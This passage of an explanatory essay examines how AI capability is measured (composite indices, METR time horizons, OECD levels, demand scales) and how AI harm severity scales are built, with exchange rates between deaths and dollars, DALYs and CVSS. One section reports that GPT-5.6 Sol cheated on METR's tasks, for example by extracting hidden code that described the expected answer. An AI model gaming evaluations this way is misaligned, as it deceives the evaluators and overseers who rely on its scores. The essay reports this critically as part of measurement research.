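Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes as a composite of 10 tests. The publisher of such a composite decides how much each test counts. Epoch chooses which benchmarks to include in its index but doesn't set their weights by hand. Instead, a test's influence depends on its estimated slope and on where the models' scores fall.

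Chosen weights are easier to explain and debate, but the parts still need a common scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports results on one of its index's tests, GDPval-AA, as Elo ratings and results on others as percentages, so somebody has to choose how to convert them before combining them. Epoch avoids this by leaving out benchmarks with Elo-style scores. The two indices also use unrelated units. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 6 points on its index, but that lead cannot be converted into ECI points.

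Evaluators also have to choose the test conditions. Claude Fable 5 refuses some requests, and an evaluator can either count a refusal as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. The resulting score partly reflects the older model's performance, which is reasonable for a customer who will use the product as sold but misleading for a regulator who wants to know what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards.

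The two publishers also update their indexes differently. When Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index, it re-scored only the newest models. Globaia could therefore no longer continue its series from 2023 and switched its chart to Epoch's index. Epoch refits old and new models together, which keeps them on one scale but changes their scores. A law that names either index without a version therefore leaves its cut-off undefined. With Epoch's index, legislators could instead name a reference model and require regulators to compare each new model with it in the same fit.

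## Anchoring capability in human performance

Human performance is a more familiar reference than another AI model. Naming a reference model fixes a point on an index but doesn't show a legislator what a model at that point can do. Evaluators can time people on the same tasks as the models and report capability in hours of human work. They can also define ordered levels of human-like ability and decide which level each model has reached.

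### From human times to a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts by timing people on its tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as contractors in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, who generally get the same instructions as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. It excludes failed attempts, so a task that most people fail can still count as short if the few who finish it are quick.

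METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. In symbols,

log(P/(1 − P)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t),

where *P* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. This looks like the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but there the software estimates difficulty from the models' own scores. Here difficulty comes from people, so adding a new model does not change the difficulty of old tasks.

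Suppose the fit gives *h* = 4 hours and β = 0.7.

| Human time | Doublings from 4 hours | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −4 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 1 hour | −2 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | +2 | −1.4 | 20% |

The model's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is about one hour. By the same formula, its 99% horizon is about two and a half minutes and its 10% horizon is about 35 hours. METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from the AI security company Irregular, proposes choosing a success rate, such as 10%, and finding the difficulty at which the model succeeds at that rate. A low rate suits a rule about attackers who can easily retry, and a high rate suits a rule about work where a single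 failure would be serious.

The choice of success rate can also change how models rank, because METR fits a separate β for each model. A model with a 50% horizon of three hours and a β of 1.4 has an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. It ranks below the four-hour model at 50% but above it at 80%.

When analysts fit one slope to tasks of all lengths, a model's failures on short tasks can raise its 50% horizon. The failures flatten the curve, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. If analysts recode all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter.

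A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can succeed reliably on some tasks of that length and fail reliably on others. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help an attacker less than if every task had a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

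### Linear and logarithmic readings

Hours form a ratio scale, so we can meaningfully say that one model's time horizon is twice another's, but whether that model is twice as capable depends on how capability relates to hours.

METR's estimates are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to hours, this 426-minute increase is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If capability is proportional to the logarithm of hours, the increase is log₂(719/293), or about 1.3 doublings. In the release notes for the current version of its tasks, METR (2026) put GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes, so on this scale the increase is roughly a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

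Few people would accept the linear result, though the size of the step is uncertain. In January 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. That interval includes METR's later estimate for Opus 4.6. Both models faced the same tasks, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the separate intervals imply.

Supporters of the logarithmic reading argue that human completion time itself grows exponentially with difficulty. Psychometricians find that the times people take on a task follow a roughly lognormal distribution, which means that people differ by multiples rather than by a fixed number of minutes. Leaving out random variation, a common model is

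log T = d − a,

where *T* is the completion time, *d* the task's difficulty and *a* the person's ability. Each further unit of difficulty multiplies the time by the same factor. If AI models can handle tasks that are harder by the same amount each year, their horizons will grow exponentially even though their progress is steady. Someone fluent in Portuguese might translate a page in 20 minutes, while someone who has to learn the language first might need 2,000 hours. The second person takes 6,000 times as long, but we would hesitate to call the first 6,000 times as good at translation.

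The case for the logarithm rests on judgements like the one about the translators, because the lognormal pattern in the timings cannot justify it alone. The difference can be rewritten as a ratio, T = D/A, without changing any prediction, just as Elo ratings can be rewritten as Bradley-Terry strengths.

One argument for the linear reading is that an employer who pays by the hour saves twice as much when a model takes over an eight-hour task as when it takes over a four-hour one. But a longer horizon matters only for work that people cannot easily split up. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so a model with a one-hour horizon could already do much of that work.

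The value of a longer horizon therefore depends on how much paid work comes in long tasks. Suppose an employer pays for 1,000 hours a year each of tasks that last one to two hours, two to four hours, and four to eight hours. Each doubling of the horizon then adds 1,000 paid hours that an AI system could work, so the value of its labour grows with the logarithm of the horizon. If the amounts are instead 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hours, the value grows linearly with the horizon. Surveys of how people spend their working time could show which case better fits a given occupation.

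The shape of METR's chart also depends on how task lengths are distributed. They are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points of tasks solved. Growth that looks exponential when plotted in hours therefore looks roughly linear when plotted as raw percentages.

### Changing tasks and the 16-hour ceiling

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to different testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. The gap between the two models grew from 4.7 to 5.9 doublings, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but a rule based on the gap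 between two models would have given a different result.

The suite contains too few long tasks to measure the strongest models. Only 31 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR has human times for just five of them and estimates for the other 26. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A legislator who sets a cut-off at 40 hours on this suite would therefore be relying on measurements that METR considers unreliable.

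In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks raise the scale's upper limit, but if their human times are estimates, the scale depends less on timed human performance where policy needs it most.

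### How cheating changes the result

A time horizon also depends on what counts as success. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
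|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures come from the same runs by the same model, but the highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest. That gap is more than three times the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved by permitted means, though it may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets past the scorer, which matters to someone worried about hacking but is weak evidence of whether the model can do the intended work. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can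 influence how often a model cheats.

METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. The time horizon was meant to settle whether the model was far beyond the state of the art but did not, so METR used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that it was not.

### The OECD's five levels

The OECD, which also runs international comparisons of human skills, rates AI capability using written descriptions of levels instead of hours. Its AI Capability Indicators consist of nine scales, including language, problem solving and manipulation. Each scale has five levels, and the highest is full human equivalence. More than 50 experts helped develop the indicators over five years. The published beta version placed the AI systems of the time between levels 2 and 3.

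Experts wrote the level descriptions and then matched existing benchmarks and example systems to them. They did not give people and AI systems the same new test. For the language scale, reviewers sampled half of about 40 types of task that researchers use. For creativity, the OECD says that no comprehensive benchmark exists, so the experts relied largely on examples.

Each level bundles several abilities, and systems do not always acquire them together. ChatGPT 4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, are both at level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT has better social memory and is better at solving social problems, but it has no body, while AIBO has a body and some basic social perception. In problem solving, the OECD puts language models at level 3 for handling problems in everyday language, but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they can solve. Reporting a single level either hides this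 difference or requires a rule for combining the two levels.

The OECD's descriptions do not define the size of the difference between level 3 and level 4. On the language scale, moving from level 3 to level 4 involves better use of context, more types of input, more languages and a new way of updating the system. Nobody has shown that these changes together equal the gain from level 2 to level 3. Even the order can be unclear when a system meets some conditions of level 4 but misses some of level 3. The levels still help policymakers see what a system lacks, because each one describes what a system should be able to do reliably.

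### Demand levels for individual tasks

The demand scales of Zhou and colleagues assign levels to tasks instead of whole systems. Each scale has a rubric that describes demands from 0 to 5 or more, with three example tasks at every level. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. This puzzle may demand level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

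Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions, which produced 289,944 ratings, and compared these with human ratings. They then tested 15 language models on questions from 63 tasks. For each dimension, they plotted each model's success against demand and summarised the curve as an ability score. Larger models mostly scored higher on knowledge, while models that write out long chains of reasoning gained in logical and quantitative reasoning. The demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than predictors that used only the text, especially on new benchmarks.

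Ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one addition, but they do not require better arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues measure this extra difficulty on a separate scale, with a rubric for volume. METR deals with the same problem by not counting a set of short problems as a long task.

A scale can predict performance well without having equal steps, and it is also unclear what a step is meant to represent. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes the rubrics as designed so that doubling a demand halves the log-odds of success. Taken literally, this means a success rate that starts above 50% would stay above 50% however hard the task became, because log-odds are positive above 50% and halving a positive number never makes it negative. The paper also gives a more usable rule of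 thumb, in which each level reduces the share of the world's population who would succeed by a factor of ten.

### Calibrating levels to the world's population

Romero and colleagues test that rule of thumb and propose replacing it with measured steps. If a share *p* of the world's population would succeed on a task, its level is

L = −log_B(p).

With a base *B* of 10, a task that one person in 100 can do is at level 2, and a task that one person in 1,000 can do is at level 3. Subtracting level 3 from level 4 is then meaningful, because each one-level increase divides the share of people who succeed by *B*.

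Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population on these tasks. Romero and colleagues therefore took questions and human success rates from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and a reasoning test from UK Biobank. They gave a language model a description of the people who took each test and used it to estimate how the whole world would do. For each dimension, they selected questions whose demand on that dimension was at least as high as on any other, averaged the estimated difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line to the averages. If the line rises by *m* powers of ten per level, the base is 10^m, so a slope of 1.5 gives a base of about 32.

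| Dimension | Fitted base | Three levels higher divides the share who succeed by |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | About 4,900 |
| Original rule of thumb | 10 | 1,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 130 |
| Comprehension and expression | About 1 | About 1 |

These results are good evidence against comparing uncalibrated levels across dimensions. Raising volume by one level greatly reduces the number of people who succeed, while raising comprehension by one level hardly changes it. For understanding other minds, the fitted line even slopes the wrong way, probably because few questions were at levels 3 and 4.

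The evidence for the calibrated levels is weaker. Romero and colleagues checked the method by giving language models the success rate of one group, such as younger test-takers, and asking for the rate among all test-takers. On ICAR, a public test of reasoning, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the unadjusted group rates. On TIMSS, the estimates correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, whereas the unadjusted group rates correlated at about 0.83. The adjustment seems to have made the ranking of questions worse on TIMSS, the more internationally varied test, which is a concern for a method meant to cover the whole world.

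Small errors in the estimated share also matter more at high levels. If the true share of people who can do a task is 0.1%, the task belongs at level 3 in base 10. An estimate of 3.1% is only 3 percentage points too high, but it puts the task at level 1.5. School tests contain few questions that only one person in 1,000 can answer, so the top of the scale depends heavily on extrapolation.

Romero and colleagues call their levels a ratio scale, but they use two formulas that differ by half a level. A task that one person in 100 can do is at level 2 under one formula and level 2.5 under the other. Switching formulas preserves the differences between levels but changes their ratios, so the claim that level 4 is twice level 2 is meaningful only if the zero point is fixed.

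Even an accurate share measures how rare a skill is, which can differ from how difficult it is. About 13 million people speak Hungarian, or 0.16% of the world's population, so reading a simple Hungarian sentence would be at about level 2.8, even though Hungarian children do it every day. If more people learned the language, the level would fall without any change in the sentence or in any AI model.

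### Choosing a human anchor for a rule

Hours are the easiest of these units to understand and to misread. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a day's work in any job. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and require no knowledge of a particular workplace, so METR compares its timed workers to new hires or freelancers. Models do worse on messier tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark suggests. This is a good reason not to apply the benchmark's hours directly to a workplace, but it does not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

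Levels defined by descriptions are harder to misread in this way, because readers need the description to know what "level 3" means. But officials may disagree about whether a system meets that description, whereas analysts using METR's data and method should calculate the same time horizon.

Every human anchor depends on which people are timed. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's code. If experts were ten times as fast on every task, all horizons would fall by the same factor, so the ratios between models would stay the same, but a legal cut-off in hours would need changing. If experts saved a larger share of the time on longer tasks, the ratios would change too. For example, tasks that take contractors one hour and 16 hours are four doublings apart, but if experts need 30 minutes and four hours, the tasks are only three doublings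 apart.

Using the world's population as the reference group avoids having to choose a profession, but it may be the wrong comparison for a safety rule. A rule about novices depends on what novices can do with and without the model, and a rule about automating AI research depends on how the model compares with researchers. The share of all people who could do the task matters less in both cases.

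A single human-based number also hides uneven abilities. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Capability indices show the same unevenness. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering index.

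A rule about one kind of work can use a time horizon for that work if it specifies the task suite, the success rate, the people who supplied the times and how cheating is treated. For a danger that depends on several abilities, a profile of demand levels is more useful because it can show which ability a model still lacks. The rule can set a separate cut-off on each scale.

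## Building a scale of harm

A profile of abilities shows what a model can do, but a rule about severe harm must also state how much damage counts as severe. Anyone building a scale of harm must decide which harms to include, what unit to measure them in, how far apart to place the levels, and how much of one kind of harm equals a given amount of another.

### Which harms count

California's SB 53 counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage towards a catastrophe. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) includes more kinds of harm. It builds on a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely and how severe an accident would be, and defines six Harm Severity Levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Each level has example outcomes for deaths, financial losses, jobs, geopolitics, the economy, the environment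 and social order.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, with examples for ten areas, including privacy and democratic norms. It reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

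None of the ten areas covers harm to animals or AI systems, although one of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to rate this risk using the examples for human and civil rights, adjusting them where appropriate. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, not a judgement about the risk's importance, and the researchers left the risk out of their main chart.

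An assessor using a long list of harms can also count the same loss more than once. If an AI system bankrupts a large employer, the lost money, lost jobs and damage to the industry fall under three different headings in Wisakanto and colleagues' table. An assessor who adds up the headings counts the bankruptcy three times, but can avoid this by taking only the highest level under any heading.

The builder must also decide which harms to add together. SB 53 concerns a single incident. If a medical chatbot gives fatal advice to 10,000 people in separate conversations over a year, there may be no single incident with more than 50 casualties. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that thresholds should cover small harms that compound as well as single catastrophes. A rule that did this would need to total the harm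 per year or per model, and would need a way to decide which deaths the AI system caused.

### Whether badness is proportional to the count

Deaths are a count and dollars form a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that one disaster killed twice as many people or cost twice as much as another. These ratios alone do not establish that the first disaster was twice as bad.

There is a good argument for making the harm score proportional to the number of deaths. The thousandth victim of a disaster loses as much as the first, so a scale that gives the thousandth death less weight treats that person as less important. Psychologists have found that people's concern often rises more slowly than the number of victims, but a description of how people react is a poor reason to build the same reaction into a law.

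Scoring harm in proportion to deaths is less convincing at the top of the scale. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. In deaths, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the war that kills everyone would end human history. Regulators can keep a scale proportional to deaths unless they agree with Parfit, in which case they need one that rises much faster than the death count near extinction.

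It is doubtful that harm is proportional to financial loss at any point on the scale, because the same loss hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Raman and colleagues make the same point about countries, noting that a rich one might be able to afford infrastructure damage that would be catastrophic elsewhere. A worldwide cut-off of $1 billion therefore allows more harm in a small, poor country than in the United States.

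### Spacing the levels

Severity levels usually cover ranges of deaths or dollars, so the builder has to choose the boundaries between them. Wisakanto and colleagues chose theirs with Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the previous two (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and so on). If *F*(*k*) is the *k*th number in the series, then

upper end of level *n* = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7).

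The upper end of level 1 is F(8), or 21 deaths, and the upper end of level 2 is 21 × 34, or 714. The table lists the lower ends instead, so each result appears, rounded, as the start of the next level. For level 6, the formula gives an upper end of about 117 billion deaths, some 14 times the number of people alive, so in practice the top level has no upper limit.

| Level | Starts at (deaths) | Exact product | Multiple of previous start | Step in powers of ten | Start with equal multiples |
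|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 1.32 | 55 |
| 3 | 700 | 714 | 34 | 1.53 | 3,025 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 39,270 | 55 | 1.74 | About 166,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 3,495,030 | 89 | 1.95 | About 9.2 million |
| 6 | 500 million | 503,284,320 | 144 | 2.16 | About 503 million |

The steps are unequal both in deaths and in the logarithm of deaths. Neighbouring Fibonacci numbers in this range differ by a factor of about 1.6, so each step is longer than the one before by about 0.21 in the base-10 logarithm of deaths.

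The last column shows where the levels would start if every step multiplied deaths by 55. The top level would start at almost exactly the same number of deaths, but all the boundaries in between would be higher. A disaster that killed 2,000 people would drop from level 3 to level 2, and one that killed 100,000 would drop from level 4 to level 3.

Wisakanto and colleagues justify the growing steps between levels as reflecting how AI's impacts can cascade through society to different scales. Cascades are a good reason to expect some very large disasters, but a weaker reason for growing steps, because the assessor is supposed to rate the final outcome of a chain of events, including any amplification. If a power failure leads to hospital deaths, the total already includes those deaths.

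They also say that they chose the starting point of the series to give meaningful and practical levels. Starting from the previous Fibonacci number, 13, would put the boundaries at 13, 273, 9,282, about 510,000 and about 45 million deaths. The series gives no reason to prefer either set, so the choice rests on their judgment of where one kind of disaster ends and another begins. They could have defended the boundaries on that basis without the formula.

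Scales whose levels rise by equal multiples are more common. The scale in the Delphi study draws on work by Mylius and on the AI Harm Framework that Hoffmann and Frase published in 2023 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Raman and colleagues describe the framework's severity scale as generally logarithmic, to emphasise how quickly the potential damage from AI could escalate. Such a scale suits rough forecasts, since an expert may know only that a disaster would kill thousands rather than millions. But if the level numbers measured badness, going from 10 deaths to 100 would be as bad as going from 1 million to 10 million. Few people would accept this, so the numbers are best read as a ranking.

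### Implied exchange rates

When a scale puts a number of deaths and a sum of money at the same level, dividing the sum by the number of deaths gives an implied exchange rate.

| Scale and level | Harm to people | Financial harm | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues, level 1 | 1 death | $10 million | $10 million |
| Level 2 | 20 deaths | $200 million | $10 million |
| Level 3 | 700 deaths | $7 billion | $10 million |
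| Level 4, as printed | 40,000 deaths | $40 billion | $1 million |
| Level 5 | 3.5 million deaths | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| Level 6 | 500 million deaths | $400 trillion | $0.8 million |
| SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The $40 billion at Wisakanto and colleagues' level 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion. Their table has about 300 people out of work for a year or more for each death at level 4, the same ratio as at levels 1 to 3. Hurricane Katrina, which the table lists as an example of level 3, caused about $125 billion of damage, too much for level 3 if level 4 starts at $40 billion.

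The low rate at level 6 probably has a different cause. At $10 million per death, 500 million deaths would come to $5 quadrillion, roughly ten times all the private wealth in the world. The amount of money people can lose is limited, so no fixed exchange rate can hold at the top of the scale.

The highest and lowest rates in the table differ by a factor of 200, partly because the scales count different things. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, so its rate for a death alone could be even higher.

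The rate can also change within a scale. In the Delphi study, the "substantial" level runs from 1 to 99 casualties or from $1 million to $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. At the "catastrophic" level, the rate is about $100,000 per casualty. On this scale, a cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody is "catastrophic", while a chemical attack that kills 100,000 people and costs $5 billion is only "severe". At $10 million per death, the chemical attack would be much worse, because its deaths alone would count as $1 trillion in harm.

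### Examples or prices

A scale-builder can reply that the anchors are only examples, and that listing 1 million deaths beside $100 billion doesn't mean the two are equally bad. On this view, "catastrophic" is a rough idea, and the figures only help raters recognise it. Saeri and colleagues say something close to this when they acknowledge that the anchors at one level might not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They needed some rubric to compare such different harms, and used the best one they could find.

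The reply works for a simple trigger. Legislators who attach a duty to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage can treat either as enough without thinking the two are equally bad. But a rule that puts no dollar value on casualties cannot add the two kinds of harm together. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither condition, although it is arguably worse than one that destroys $1.1 billion of property and hurts nobody.

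The reply fails once someone uses the levels to compare different kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues rank 24 risks by severity. Some mostly threaten money and others mostly threaten lives, so the ranking depends on which sums of money share a level with which numbers of deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues cannot use the reply at all, because they say they translated deaths into "isolevels" (levels of equal severity) for the other harms.

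The anchor that is easiest to reach can also dominate a forecast. If either 1 million deaths or a $100 billion loss counts as catastrophic, the probability of catastrophe is at least that of the likelier outcome. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, so these estimates may reflect the risk of large financial losses more than the risk of mass death. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, for instance because money is easy to quantify, and that small changes to the anchors could move some risks across the 10% line.

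### Putting a value on death and illness

Economists have a standard way to justify an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, called the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their own risk of death this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then

$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million.

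Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life from surveys and from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. US government agencies use values of roughly $10 million to $14 million. The usual rate in Wisakanto and colleagues' table is near the bottom of that range, and the Delphi study's top level is about a hundredth of the agencies' values.

This method can justify a number, but it applies to small risks. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death would not accept $10 million in exchange for certain death. The value it places on a life also rises with income, because richer people can pay more for safety. A global scale that used local values would count a death in a poor country for less, while one that used a single value would depart from what people there would pay. Wage data can't determine which to use, so the scale's builder has to make a moral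 choice.

Health researchers avoid dollars by measuring lost years of healthy life. One disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one such year, and the total for an event is

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × the condition's weight),

where the weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose one accident kills 50 people who would each have lived another ten years, and another leaves 1,000 people with a condition of weight 0.2 for 50 years. The first costs 500 DALYs and the second costs 10,000. A count of deaths ranks the first accident as worse, while a count of deaths and serious injuries gives 50 against 1,000.

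The weights need their own justification. For the 2010 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, researchers described two people at a time to about 30,000 respondents and asked which was healthier. They used an assumed curve to turn the answers into distances, much as Elo ratings do with match results, and asked further questions to place death on the same scale. DALYs also count an old person's death as a smaller loss than a young person's. This may suit a hospital planner, but a legislator who thinks every killing is equally serious would reject it. Raman and colleagues note that the level of risk people accept may also change a lot if regulators measure quality of life instead of lives lost.

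### Harms with no natural unit

There is no unit for measuring the loss of a right. A regulator can count the people affected and the years the loss lasts, but a million people whose emails leak have not suffered the same harm as a million people who lose the right to vote. Multiplying people by years is therefore useful only for comparing losses of the same right.

The usual solution is to describe the levels in words. The top level of the Delphi scale, for example, includes global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. Such descriptions can be ranked if raters agree on which is worse. To put these harms on the same scale as deaths, a builder could ask people to compare pairs, such as a year without elections in a country of 10 million people and an accident that kills 500. Inconsistent answers or refusals to choose would be evidence against a common scale.

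Some people would refuse on principle to set an exchange rate for rights, because they see a right as a limit on what anyone may do for the sake of a larger total benefit. A rule-maker can respect this view by setting a separate cut-off for violations of rights or prohibiting them outright, neither of which needs an exchange rate. Raman and colleagues recommend evaluating harm to fundamental rights alongside technical tests, and working with vulnerable groups to identify how AI could worsen systemic risks.

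### Averages of severity levels

People tend to calculate with the level numbers on a harm scale, but averages of ordinal ratings depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. In the Delphi study, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tie for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome and competition a 16.6% chance. Numbering the catastrophic level 10 instead of 5 would break the tie by raising the means to about 4.57 and 4.32, respectively.

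The probabilities are the better figures to report because they do not depend on how anyone numbers the levels. The confidence intervals for the two risks overlap (16.9% to 26.4% and 12.0% to 21.6%), so their order is uncertain in any case.

### A severity score from a formula

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), long used in computer security, rates the severity of software flaws from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1, which allows 101 scores. An analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and how much data it exposes. A formula turns each of the 2,592 possible combinations of answers into a score.

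Businesses attach consequences to these scores. Under the payment-card industry's security standard, an internet-facing system normally fails its required scan if it has a flaw that scores 4.0 or higher.

The formula in version 3 converts the answers into numbers and then multiplies and adds them. For a flaw that affects only the component that contains it,

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

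exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for some and 0.56 for total loss. The other four letters stand for how the attacker gains access, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether it depends on a user doing something. If there is any impact, the score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

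The values 0, 0.22 and 0.56 keep "none", "some" and "total" in order, but other values would too, and the choice can change which flaw ranks higher. For example, a flaw with the highest possible rating for ease of exploitation scores 7.5 if it causes a total loss of confidentiality but no other loss. A second flaw, equally easy to exploit, scores 7.3 if it causes some loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If "some" were worth 0.25 instead of 0.22, the second flaw would score 7.6 and rank above the first.

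The official specification does not explain these constants, according to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The system's maintainers had sorted a set of real flaws into five severity levels and hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced their judgements. The equation therefore summarises expert opinion, and the study tested how well it does so.

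The researchers took the 66 combinations of answers that cover 90% of the flaws in the US national database. Twelve experts from the group that maintains the system compared the combinations two at a time, rating the first as much less severe, less severe, equally severe, more severe or much more severe. The researchers merged the twelve sets of comparisons by a voting procedure. They then looked for scores that agreed with all the merged comparisons and were as close as possible to the official scores. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

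This is good evidence that the formula reflects its maintainers' order of severity. It is weaker evidence about spacing, because the comparisons recorded distance only as "more" or "much more", and the researchers chose, of the scores consistent with the comparisons, those most favourable to the formula. The study also did not test whether the experts were right about the damage that flaws cause. Still, builders of AI severity scales could usefully run the same test on their own levels.

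### Disagreement between raters

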